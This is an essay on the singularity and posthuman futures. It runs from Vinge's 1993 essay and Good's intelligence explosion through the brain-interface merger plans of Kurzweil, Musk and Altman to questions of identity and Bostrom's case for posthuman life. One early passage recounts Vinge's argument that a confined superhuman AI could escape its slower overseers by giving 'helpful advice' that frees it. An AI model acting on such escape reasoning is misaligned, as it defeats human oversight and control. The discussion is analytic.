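# Posthuman survival after a technological singularity: when augmentation would free people and when it would subjugate them

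## The question and its first clear statement: Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds greater than human ones begin to drive progress and older ways of predicting the future stop working. Most writing on the subject is about whether humanity would survive such an event. Less has been written about what life would be like for people who survived by linking their brains to computers, altering their biology, or running their minds as software. Some thinkers expect such people to live longer and freer lives than anyone has so far. Others expect them to end up as cheap labour, as property, or as components of something larger, which raises the question of whether extinction would be any worse.

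Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, set out the question in a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether people could guide events "so that we may survive". He had already written about the idea in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". But it was in the 1993 essay that he sorted the possible outcomes for humans and asked which of them anyone should want.

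### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms humans in almost every domain. A mind that outdid the best mathematicians, generals and novelists at their own work would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster.

A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or continuous with them, whose abilities far exceed those of any present human. One example would be a woman born in 1990 who, after centuries of enhancement, can hold a national library in memory and follow a thousand conversations at once. Vinge uses the word more loosely, for the era after the singularity, regardless of who lives in it.

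Augmentation is any technical change that raises a person's mental or bodily capacities. It has three main routes:

- A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it, as when an implant lets a paralysed patient move a cursor by intending to.
- Biological change works on the body's own material, as when doctors edit an embryo's genes so that the child will age more slowly.
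- Brain emulation, or uploading, copies the working of a particular brain into a program closely enough that the program behaves as that person would, so that an emulated grandmother would still tell her own stories in her own way.

Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arrive, which only partly overlap with these. Computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhuman; or biology might improve the human intellect. He didn't list emulation, although his later remarks on minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves fit it well.

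### Good's intelligence explosion

Vinge's singularity rests on an argument by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Good opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

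Vinge accepted Good's idea of a runaway growth in machine intelligence but rejected the idea that the machine would be docile. In his view, people could no more use such a machine as a tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person.

Good's argument is weakest where it moves from "can design a better machine" to "explosion". His premises do not specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If the first redesign adds ten points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twenty points. A runaway requires gains that stay the same size or grow while the rounds get shorter. Vinge saw this, and in the future he imagined without a singularity, hardware progress levels off in the early 2000s because nobody manages to automate the design work behind it. The world would then have very powerful machines but no way to improve them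 further, which he thought people might experience as both a golden age and an end of progress.

People still disagree about the same step in the argument now that machines do much of the design work. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that handing tasks to AI, automating whole processes, speeding up progress and setting off an explosion are different things, and that evidence for the earlier ones is not evidence for the last. He expects people to keep the jobs that fall between well-specified tasks, which would leave a human bottleneck, and he regards that bottleneck as essential to keeping control. Research on recursive self-improvement is at an early stage. Wen (2026) concluded in a survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change, but that the studies do not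 yet establish improvement that reliably accelerates.

### The forecast

Vinge based his date on the steady growth of computing power. Because AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for thirty years, he committed to a specific range, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He reasoned that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations much faster would, he argued, differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals.

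With four years of that window left, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Vinge in an October lecture to an International Monetary Fund audience and declared that the singularity had begun (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI assistance with some 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for the speed-up, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

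That is Good's feedback loop, with people still taking part in it. Doubling the pace falls well short of a runaway, but Vinge's date has held up far better than Good's. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it or contain it

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic. That advantage is so compelling that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and feared it.

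The argument assumes that rivals can evade or outpace a ban. Vinge allows that everyone might fear the singularity, but he never considers an agreement that the parties could check and enforce. Whether such an agreement is feasible depends on how visible the dangerous activity is. Narayanan thinks that a closed loop, in which AI systems build their successors without people, is easier to regulate than most of the alternatives. If he is right, Vinge should have claimed only that the singularity may happen, not that it will.

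The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. One of their days would give you some 2,700 years to plan. Over a few years of your own time, he argued, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

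Speed alone may not be enough to free a confined mind, since thinking faster gives it more time but little more information about its jailers than the narrow communication link carries. Vinge considered the fast thinker the easy case. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a different quality. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years would not reach a single human insight. If a confined mind surpassed its jailers as much as they surpass dogs, they would have no good way to judge which of its advice was safe to take.

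The remaining option was to build rules into the mind itself, like the laws that govern Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. Vinge expected that any rules strict enough for safety would make a machine clearly less able than machines without them, so human competition would favour the dangerous models. This repeats his argument about bans, and it fails if safety rules reduce ability only slightly. He still found the idea attractive. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free, and he added that he might wish to become such a creature himself.

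### Three outcomes

Vinge wrote that the era after the singularity could be "pretty bad". The first possibility he named was the physical extinction of the human race. He also cited Drexler's remark that, given all that advanced nanotechnology can do, governments might simply decide they no longer need citizens.

Vinge then writes that "physical extinction may not be the scariest possibility", the claim that made the essay a starting point for later work. He asks the reader to consider the different ways people relate to animals. A posthuman world, he suggests, would still have plenty of uses for roughly human-level automation, in the control systems of devices or the lower functions of larger minds. He borrows the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's picture of a mind as a society of simpler agents. In a strongly superhuman mind, some of those agents could be self-aware and very able, perhaps as able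 as a person. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like humans, but with a single-minded dedication to their task that would put them in a mental hospital today. None of these creatures need be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing to humans in the new world.

Vinge offers this as an analogy and does not defend two of its premises. The first is that a superintelligence would find human-like minds worth using as parts, though it could presumably design better ones. The second is that these parts would be aware. If they were not, the scenario would amount to extinction, even with the parts still working. Even if both premises hold, the scenario is worse than extinction only if such a life is bad for the one living it, and a mind wholly dedicated to signal processing might be quite content.

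In the third outcome, the best that Vinge could ask for, humans would become their own successors, and knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred. People who chose to remain unaltered would be treated kindly, and Vinge suggests they might perhaps even be given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". People might live as long as the universe can last. He thought that people still had some influence over whether events went this way, because small actions can have very large effects, though they may not know which actions would help.

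### Amplification as the gentler road

If the best outcome is for humans to become the superior minds, the obvious course is to start from humans. Vinge called this intelligence amplification, or IA, in contrast to AI, which builds a mind from nothing. His definition was broad enough to include a person with a doctorate and a good 1993 workstation, who he thought could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and decision-support programs to take guidance from their users as well as give it. He saw the Internet as a combined human and machine tool that might reach the singularity first. Direct links to the brain were a more distant form of IA. Even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims, and tapping the optic nerve might give a million bits per second, provided that surgeons could place a vast web of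 electrodes very precisely.

Vinge expected amplification to be a much easier route because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Building up from a working mind ought to be simpler than first finding out what a mind is and then building one.

That expectation has not held up well in its narrow form, because the systems now speeding up research are artificial minds and nobody has become superhuman through an implant. It has done better in its broad form. Clark told his IMF audience that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, which is a larger-scale version of Vinge's doctor at the workstation. It is hard to say how much of that increase comes from amplifying human minds and how much from people handing over the work.

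Vinge also hoped that amplification would be safer because people would take part in the change. By the end of his survey, he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might widen the options. An informal reviewer pointed out to him that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", a worry that later critics developed into full arguments about rule by an augmented minority. The worry rests on the idea that millions of years of evolution have led humans to see competition as deadly, even in a modern economy where losers copy the winners' methods and find places in their enterprises. A creature designed from scratch might be much more benign than one built around "fang and talon".

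The word "might" matters, because a designer who can leave aggression out can also put it in, and Vinge had already argued that competition favours the more dangerous model. His two claims are in tension, and neither route is clearly safer. He had a similar worry about group tools. He proposed software that would make teams more effective than their members, but warned that in politics the same automation would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

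This makes the essay hard to place in a division that later became common. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that writers use "singularity" for two different stories: the rise of artificial superintelligence, often told as a catastrophe, and the merger of human biology with technology, usually told as a triumph. Vinge told both stories in one essay and was uneasy about both.

### The mind that outgrows itself

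Even the kindest version of the singularity troubled Vinge. He argued that a mind that stays at one level of capacity cannot really live for ever, because within a few millennia it would only be repeating itself, like a loop of tape. To go on living, it must grow. Once it has grown vast, Vinge asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have" with the small mind it started as? It would contain all that its younger self had been, and far more, but the younger self might recognise little in it. Every form of augmentation raises the same question of whether the earlier and later minds would be the same person.

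The argument assumes that a mind of fixed capacity would run out of new things to do, which is plausible for a hermit but less so for someone in a changing world, surrounded by people who change too. But Vinge had a second reason for the same worry. Strongly superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech allows, pieces of self could be copied and merged, and self-awareness would grow or shrink to suit the problem. This could be seen as the old dream of people truly knowing one another, but Vinge admitted that it was also a lot like his worst case. An outside observer might be unable to tell whether a person had joined a larger mind or been absorbed by it.

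Vinge concluded that the new era is too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them, though he added that some notions of ethics would still apply. If the frame failed completely, it would be pointless to call one posthuman future free and another enslaved. But several questions keep their meaning as long as there are minds that want things and can suffer.

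### Four tests for a posthuman future

The first is who controls the augmented mind. It could be its owner, an employer, a government, the maker of its hardware, or a competitive pressure that nobody directs. Appearances will not settle this. In Vinge's best case, unaltered humans appear to be the masters of godlike servants, but nothing in his description shows that they actually control them.

A mind may be able to refuse its work, or to leave, even when someone else controls what it does. An employee under close direction can still resign, while a self-aware component with nowhere else to run cannot leave. Refusal also has to be psychologically possible, not just legally allowed. The dedicated signal processor cannot refuse because its mind was built so that refusing would never occur to it.

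How well the mind lives is another separate question, since the signal processor might be happy and a free posthuman wretched. Thinkers disagree most about scenarios in which the mind lives well but has little control, because some consider contentment under another's direction a good life and others consider it the most complete form of subjugation.

The last test is whether what happens to the mind matters for its own sake. No one has wronged an emulation or a component that feels nothing, however hard it works, but if Vinge's willing slave can feel, it needs as much attention as the people it serves. Vinge recalled a relevant principle of Good's, the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He called it a wonderful, paradoxical idea, and said that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is so hard to say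 what the superiors would get in return.

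## Merging with machines through brain interfaces: Kurzweil, Musk and Altman

Vinge thought the best outcome would be for humans to become their own successors. The best-known plan for achieving this is to join human brains to AI, which advocates call a merger. People would keep their own brains, linked by an interface to computers that do more and more of the thinking. Three men have done much to spread the idea: Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and Google researcher; Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016; and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

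Kurzweil, Musk and Altman claim, often all at once, that merger would improve people's lives, keep humans in control and save humanity from extinction. Any of these could be true without the others. If a woman's interface kept her delighted while its maker chose her opinions, her life would be pleasant but she would have no control over it. Merged people in full control of themselves could still destroy one another in a war. The human-like components in Vinge's worst case escape extinction but gain neither better lives nor control.

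### Kurzweil's timetable

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. He defines it as the point when people have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence, so it includes humans by definition, whereas Vinge's singularity might leave them behind.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each with a new way of processing information. The first four are physics and chemistry, life, brains, and human technology. The fifth starts when an AI can hold a text conversation indistinguishable from a human's, which he expects by 2029. He predicts that during the 2030s people will connect the upper levels of the neocortex, which handle abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. By then the non-biological part of a mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part,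 and by 2045 minds will have grown many millions of times over. In the sixth epoch, intelligence will spread through the universe and turn ordinary matter into computers.

According to Miles, in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*, Kurzweil expects tiny robots built from strands of DNA to swim through the brain's capillaries and connect it to machines from inside, without surgery.

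Kurzweil bases the dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design, so the price of computation falls exponentially. By his count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the sequel as it did in 2005, which fits his figure of one doubling every sixteen months. The method has worked well for his AI predictions. In Science Friday's interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he recalled that when he first proposed 2029, experts at a Stanford conference guessed on average that it would take a hundred years.

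The price curve for computation can't be used to predict when it will be safe to merge with machines by filling a brain with robots. That depends on materials, biology and clinical trials, none of which has doubled every sixteen months. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* criticizes Kurzweil more broadly for treating progress as a straight line, when its history is full of diversions and dead ends.

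Kurzweil's statements of 2026 are, if anything, bolder. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* summarises a January interview in which he kept the 2029 date and said that people would be at least a thousand times more intelligent within ten years. In July he predicted the defeat of ageing by 2032, by which he means reaching "longevity escape velocity", the point at which each year of medical progress adds at least a year of healthy life. In 2024 he had put the gain at four months a year, so that a person who lived through a year lost only eight months of remaining life. *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (Gefen, 2026) reports the reactions of scientists, who were intrigued but far from convinced. The prediction matters greatly to older people who would not otherwise live to the 2040s.

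### Musk's case for bandwidth

Musk starts from the danger that humans could end up like other primates. In remarks that Axios' *Elon Musk* reported, he said that once humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them into small corners of the world, some of them zoos. Neuralink's long-term aim is a "symbiosis" with AI that would also spread intelligence widely enough that nobody monopolises it.

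Musk explained his reasoning to the podcaster Lex Fridman in August 2024, in *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He puts average human output below one bit per second, because people say fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day than the day's 86,400 seconds. An AI might communicate at terabits per second. Musk said that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for a person to finish a sentence, because "it's like talking to a tree". By this reasoning, a faster link between brains and computers would let people communicate quickly enough to hold the AI's attention.

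Musk counts each token as a single bit, which is too low, but correcting this changes his estimate little. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day, at ten bits a word, averages about two bits per second. The gap he describes is real, but a wider channel might not close it, since the channel may not be the slowest part.

### Altman's single team

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argues that the merger has already begun. He writes that phones control what people do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. The merger could continue through electrodes in the brain, he suggests, or everyone might become close friends with a chatbot. He doubts that anything short of humanity destroying itself would stop it.

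Altman calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he thinks two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He argues that humans should therefore want a single team whose members all care about one another's well-being. Otherwise, humans may turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman has kept to the idea since, and TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes a later essay in which he writes that "the merge happens slowly".

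### Whether merged people would live better

The strongest evidence that brain interfaces improve lives comes from medicine. Vance's magazine profile *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay, describes Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who can move a cursor with his mind. Another recipient has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, and types using only his brain signals. The implants restore some of the control over their lives that illness or injury took away.

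Kurzweil expects something similar for healthy people. He predicts that a brain connected to the cloud will make its owner funnier, sexier and better at expressing love. Musk talks of seeing in radar, ultraviolet or infrared. Such abilities might well be worth having, but so far people have experienced only the loose merger that Altman describes. Altman became badly addicted to the internet, felt angry and unhappy more often, and missed having an attention span. His phone gave him vastly more knowledge and reach than his grandparents had, but it also ran software that optimised for what its makers wanted and was very hard for him to resist. A closer connection would give people more of whatever the system is built to deliver.

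### Who would control a merged mind

Merging with machines appeals to many people because it seems to offer a way to stay in charge. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, for example, argues that humans can hardly keep their collective grasp on the world unless they merge with machines faster. One problem is the difference in speed. Kurzweil puts human neural processing at several hundred cycles per second and digital technology at several billion, a ratio of roughly ten million to one. The comparison is crude because billions of neurons work at once, but the machine is also far ahead in his figures for total capacity. If the machine part has thousands of times the brain's capacity, the brain supplies less than a thousandth of the whole, and by 2045 less than a millionth.

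A human partner that small can add little to the quality of a decision. The human-computer chess teams that Vinge had hoped for played very well for some years, but chess programs are now so strong that a grandmaster who overrules one usually makes the move worse. A trader or general merged with a machine would likewise have to choose, many times a second, whether to check the machine's proposals and lose to rivals who don't, or let it decide.

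Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, builds a simple model of this. The natural brain has a processing capacity Φ, and an interface adds machine capacity, which can grow without limit. Kitamura assumes that any processing that settles whether a person truly consents must happen in the brain. The machine can help, but the brain must handle everything that passes between them, and that flow can't exceed Φ. The capacity for genuine consent therefore has a ceiling that depends only on Φ. If AI ability grows exponentially, it eventually passes that ceiling. After that, an interface can keep a person competitive only by making decisions for her. Kitamura proposes enlarging the brain itself with organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. But he assumes that larger organoids pose a greater risk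 to the person's identity, so he prefers a mixture of organoid and machine.

The ceiling follows from the assumption about consent, which people can reasonably reject. A patient consents to heart surgery without working through the surgeon's reasoning. She needs to understand what is at stake and have a way to find out whether the surgeon can be trusted. On this view, a person with a slow brain could keep control of a fast machine if someone independent could vouch for the machine, but a brain interface does not provide that independent check.

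When Fridman asked what use a superintelligence would have for people, Musk gave a better answer than his bandwidth argument, suggesting that humans could be a "source of will". He said the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, the older part of the brain behind appetite and emotion, yet works mostly to satisfy it. Phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two. A benign AI might do the same on a larger scale.

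The relationship between the limbic system and the cortex shows that a slow, simple part can set the goals of a faster, cleverer one, so an AI's greater speed does not settle whether people would stay in control. But the cortex evolved in the same body as the limbic system and dies with it, and no company can send it an update. An AI connected through a brain interface has a separate origin, separate hardware and an owner. It could also keep a person's limbic system happy without obeying it, as a farmer can keep animals contented while making every decision about their lives.

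Kurzweil argues that AI won't compete with us because it will be an extension of ourselves. In the January interview, he said that people will not be able to tell whether an idea comes from their biological or their computational intelligence. If he is right about that, it is the most worrying feature of the design, because people who can't tell which ideas come from the machine can't notice when its maker has planted one. He also told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that the singularity is the point "where we no longer have control of AI". That is hard to reconcile with AI being part of us, unless we also lose control of part of ourselves.

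### Owners, updates and pressure to adopt

A brain interface gives whoever runs its software power over the user. Even a device that only reads the brain depends on a decoder, the program that turns nerve signals into words or movements. The decoder's maker can store those signals and change how the program interprets them. A paralysed man who sees the wrong word on his screen can correct it, but he would have much less chance to do so if the decoder passed his decisions straight to other machines. A device that also writes to the brain could influence what he wants.

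Erler and Müller (2025) warn in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* that a malicious third party might hijack an interface and harm the user or other people. The company behind an AI adviser might also program it to nudge users towards choices that suit the company or its business partners. Erler and Müller propose certification, security standards, liability for makers, and systems that give a detailed justification for each recommendation.

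Kurzweil also relies on liability. When Science Friday asked him how to avoid losing control, he said that more guidelines are needed, but that companies already face heavy liability for releasing something harmful and put more effort into avoiding problems than into new developments. Liability works well for a burned scalp or a brain haemorrhage, because the victim knows that something has gone wrong. If an interface steers someone's thoughts and the steering feels like their own thinking, liability works badly because nobody complains.

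Spreading intelligence widely, as Musk hopes to do, would help if users could choose among many suppliers and change their minds later. A user can switch headsets without surgery, but changing an implant requires another operation. The suppliers of the interface and the AI are also sometimes linked. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company, and The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* reports that OpenAI has put money into it. Musk has both Neuralink and the Grok chatbot.

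People may also lose the choice of whether to have an interface. Entrepreneurs and investors expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). Erler and Müller describe early forms of this pressure. Some Chinese schools have tried headbands that monitor pupils' attention, employers are interested in reading workers' brain activity to raise productivity, and soldiers have to follow orders. They see less risk that civilians will be pressured to accept surgery in the foreseeable future. That seems right while only patients receive implants, but the risk would grow if an implant let one lawyer do the work of ten.

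In a November 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of American adults said they would not want a chip implanted in their brain to help it process information faster and more accurately. The survey also found that 56% thought widespread use of such chips would be bad for society, while 13% thought it would be good. Views may have changed since then, because the survey predates Neuralink's first human implant. Kurzweil responds to this kind of reluctance by pointing out that people once said they would never carry a phone, and now nobody leaves home without one. He means this as reassurance, but phones are also an example of an optional technology that became very hard to refuse.

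### The devices in late 2026

Neuralink's robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain, and an implant in the skull collects the signals. The design has about a thousand electrodes, but Musk said in August 2024 that only 10 to 15% were working in the first patient and that about 400 were providing signals in the second.

Neuralink has put its implant in more than thirty people. In November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a trial named LINK, which it calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a regulator uses to decide whether to approve a product. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for the trial is not approval of the implant, and that the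 announcement gave neither the number of participants nor an end date.

Neuralink has usually fallen behind its own plans. In August 2024 Musk hoped for ten recipients by the end of the year, but the company only reached its ninth in July 2025. Documents quoted in *Neurotech Notables #36* project 2,000 operations a year by 2029 and 10,000 a year by 2030, at about $50,000 each. Even at 10,000 a year, reaching a million people would take a century. Those plans are for patients, although Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reports that the company hopes to put an implant in a healthy person by 2030.

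Other companies want to avoid open surgery or electrodes. Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in January 2026, is working on ultrasound, which it hopes will reach more neurons with less damage. Subsense wants users to inhale magnetically controlled nanoparticles through the nose and wear a cap with magnetic coils that would read or stimulate neurons. Kurzweil became an adviser to the company in September. According to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026), Subsense has raised $27 million, is experimenting on mice, and showed a non-working mock-up of the cap.

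The fastest reported device comes from a rival maker of implants. Paradromics' *Think Fast* gives an information transfer rate of over 200 bits per second and calls this more than twenty times Neuralink's first reported performance, which would put the latter at ten or less. Paradromics designed the benchmark itself, and the amount of information a device can carry is not the same as the amount a person can deliberately send. Still, 200 is already past the 100 bits per second that Vinge thought would help stroke victims. The distance to a merger is much greater:

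| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| A person's output averaged over a day, by Musk's estimate | under 1 |
| Neuralink's first reported rate, as implied by Paradromics | about 10 or less |
| Paradromics' implant, on its own benchmark | over 200 |
| Musk's hope for Neuralink by about 2029 | 1,000,000 |
| An AI's communication, as Musk imagines it | 1,000,000,000,000 |

Going from 200 bits to a million takes about twelve doublings, and reaching a trillion takes about thirty-two. With one doubling a year, rates would reach a megabit in the late 2030s and a terabit in the late 2050s. Nobody knows what rate would make a brain and a computer into one mind. The nearest natural example is the two halves of the human brain, which exchange signals over some 200 million nerve fibres, about 200,000 times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's implant. A merger would also require signals to travel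 both ways, and the rates in the first three rows measure only output from the brain.

### Whether merger could prevent extinction

Kurzweil's dates weaken the claim that merger would save humanity. He predicts that AI will match people by 2029 and improve itself during the 2030s, but that the great expansion of human minds will not be complete until 2045. If superhuman AI is dangerous, people will face it before they have merged with anything. Altman can answer that the merge is gradual and already under way, but phones and chatbots give nobody the power to resist a hostile superintelligence.

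Altman's argument about two species has another gap. It assumes that an AI would want to dominate and that merging with people would remove that desire. People would be safe without merging if the AI already cared about them, and if it didn't, an interface would give it direct access to their brains. The team Altman describes is safe because its members care about everyone else, but his essay doesn't explain how connecting them would make them care. Belonging to one species hasn't stopped humans from fighting each other throughout their history.

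An advocate might reply that sharing a life would create shared interests, as it does in a marriage, so an AI that had spent decades as half of a person might come to treat that person's welfare as its own. This is possible, but it works best if each side needs the other, and on Kurzweil's figures the machine would soon have little need for the brain. It also would not change how an AI that had never merged with anyone treats people. Some critics go further and argue, as Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* does, that a successful merge would itself be human extinction.

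### Whether the merged person is still you

All three claims assume that someone who merges with a machine remains the same person. The philosopher David Chalmers examined a gradual version of the problem in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month for a hundred months, using circuits that do exactly what the lost neurons did. After the first operation he talks and remembers as before, so it is natural to think he is the same man. The same goes for each later operation. If no single step ends his life, the wholly artificial mind at the end is still him.

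Arguments that rely on small steps can mislead. Taking one grain of sand from a heap never seems to destroy it, but taking enough of them does. Chalmers, though, also considers how the man might lose consciousness. If it vanished all at once, one tiny replacement would have switched off a mind. If it faded slowly, he would at some stage be half-conscious while sincerely insisting that everything looked as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible. He is less sure about sudden uploading, in which a machine scans the brain and starts a copy. If the original survives the scan, there are two people, and the copy seems to be somebody new. It is hard to see why the original's death should turn that copy into him.

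The philosopher Susan Schneider objects to merging with machines even if chips can support consciousness. "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you", she writes in a passage quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). She argues that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. Chalmers's argument for gradual replacement doesn't answer this objection, because it depends on each circuit doing the same job as the neurons it replaces, whereas an enhancement is useful only if it does something different. His argument therefore supports repairing a brain, but gives little support for multiplying a mind's capacity by a million.

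Kurzweil would answer that a person is a changing pattern rather than a particular set of molecules. He told Fortune that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". Growing up is a fair example, since an adult of forty has far greater powers than she had at four and nobody thinks the child died. But most of the adult's powers grew out of the child's own brain, while almost all of Kurzweil's merged mind would be added from outside. When the biological brain died, the merged mind would lose less than a thousandth of its capacity and might hardly notice, but if Musk is right that the brain supplies the will, the mind would no longer want anything.

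Experts also disagree about whether a person would survive uploading. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains in the hope of later revival. They asked whether an emulation of the preserved brain, done as well as possible, would bring the person back with continuity of experience. Sixteen at least leaned towards yes, five leaned towards no or firmly expected no, and one was unsure. The respondents are likely to be hopeful about revival because they have built careers on it. Philosophers are more divided over a related case, a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40.1% called it death and 35.2% called it survival.

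Trying emulation would not settle whether the person survives it. One practitioner remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would still express enthusiasm, simply because it was faithful. It would say the same thing whether the original had survived or died. Practitioners who accept emulation as survival also disagree about copies. Some think each copy immediately becomes a separate person, whose deletion is a death. Others think identity lies mainly in memory, and would sometimes allow people to create and delete copies as long as the memories last.

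McKenzie and colleagues note that if an emulation would be the person herself, which is the hopeful answer, she has more reason to fear that her mind will run on an operating system controlled by someone who may not have her interests at heart. If it would only be a copy, she can regard its fate as somebody else's misfortune, even if she distrusts the company running it.

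## A posthuman life without want: Bostrom's utopia and the objection from dependence

A person might accept the risk of running on somebody else's machinery if the life it offered were good enough. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people alive today could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He doesn't claim that posthuman life would be good in general, and he accepts that some forms of it would be wretched.

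### Why a present human might want it

Bostrom calls someone posthuman if at least one of three capacities far exceeds what any human can now reach without new technology: health span (the ability to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition (which includes reasoning and a feel for music and humour), and emotion (the ability to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people). By this definition, a woman of ordinary intelligence who was as fit at 170 as at 25 would be posthuman.

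Bostrom asks readers to imagine becoming posthuman slowly. At first a bad knee heals, difficult books begin to make sense, and playing saxophone in a jazz band becomes more appealing than watching four hours of television a day. By their 170th birthday they are sharing thoughts with friends in a language that unaugmented people could not follow. Most people would welcome the early steps, and Bostrom sees no obvious place to stop.

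His evidence comes mainly from the old and ill, who are best placed to judge. In one study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health, and another 27.8% would give up at most one month in twelve. Younger people tend to underestimate how much the old and ill value their lives. They may also be poor judges of their own wishes. In one survey, only 27% said they would like to reach 100, but 64% said reaching it would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol.

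This is good evidence that people of 90 want to live to 91, but little evidence of what people of 500 would want. Bostrom answers that a long health span is an option that people can decline at any age.

On cognition, Bostrom observes that gifted musicians seem at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music. An extra $100 means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but extra ability does not seem to lose value in the same way. He admits that he is relying on anecdote, and that people who became very able may have wanted ability more from the start. Emotion is harder to argue about because nobody can describe a feeling that no human brain can produce. Bostrom compares today's adults to children who can't see why grown-ups make such a fuss about romantic love.

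He also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea. It would be strange to assume that everything valuable lies in the valley, or that the best possible lives all fall within present human capacities. But a larger territory probably holds worse places too. The comparison supports the claim that some posthuman lives would be excellent, but not the claim that people would get to live them.

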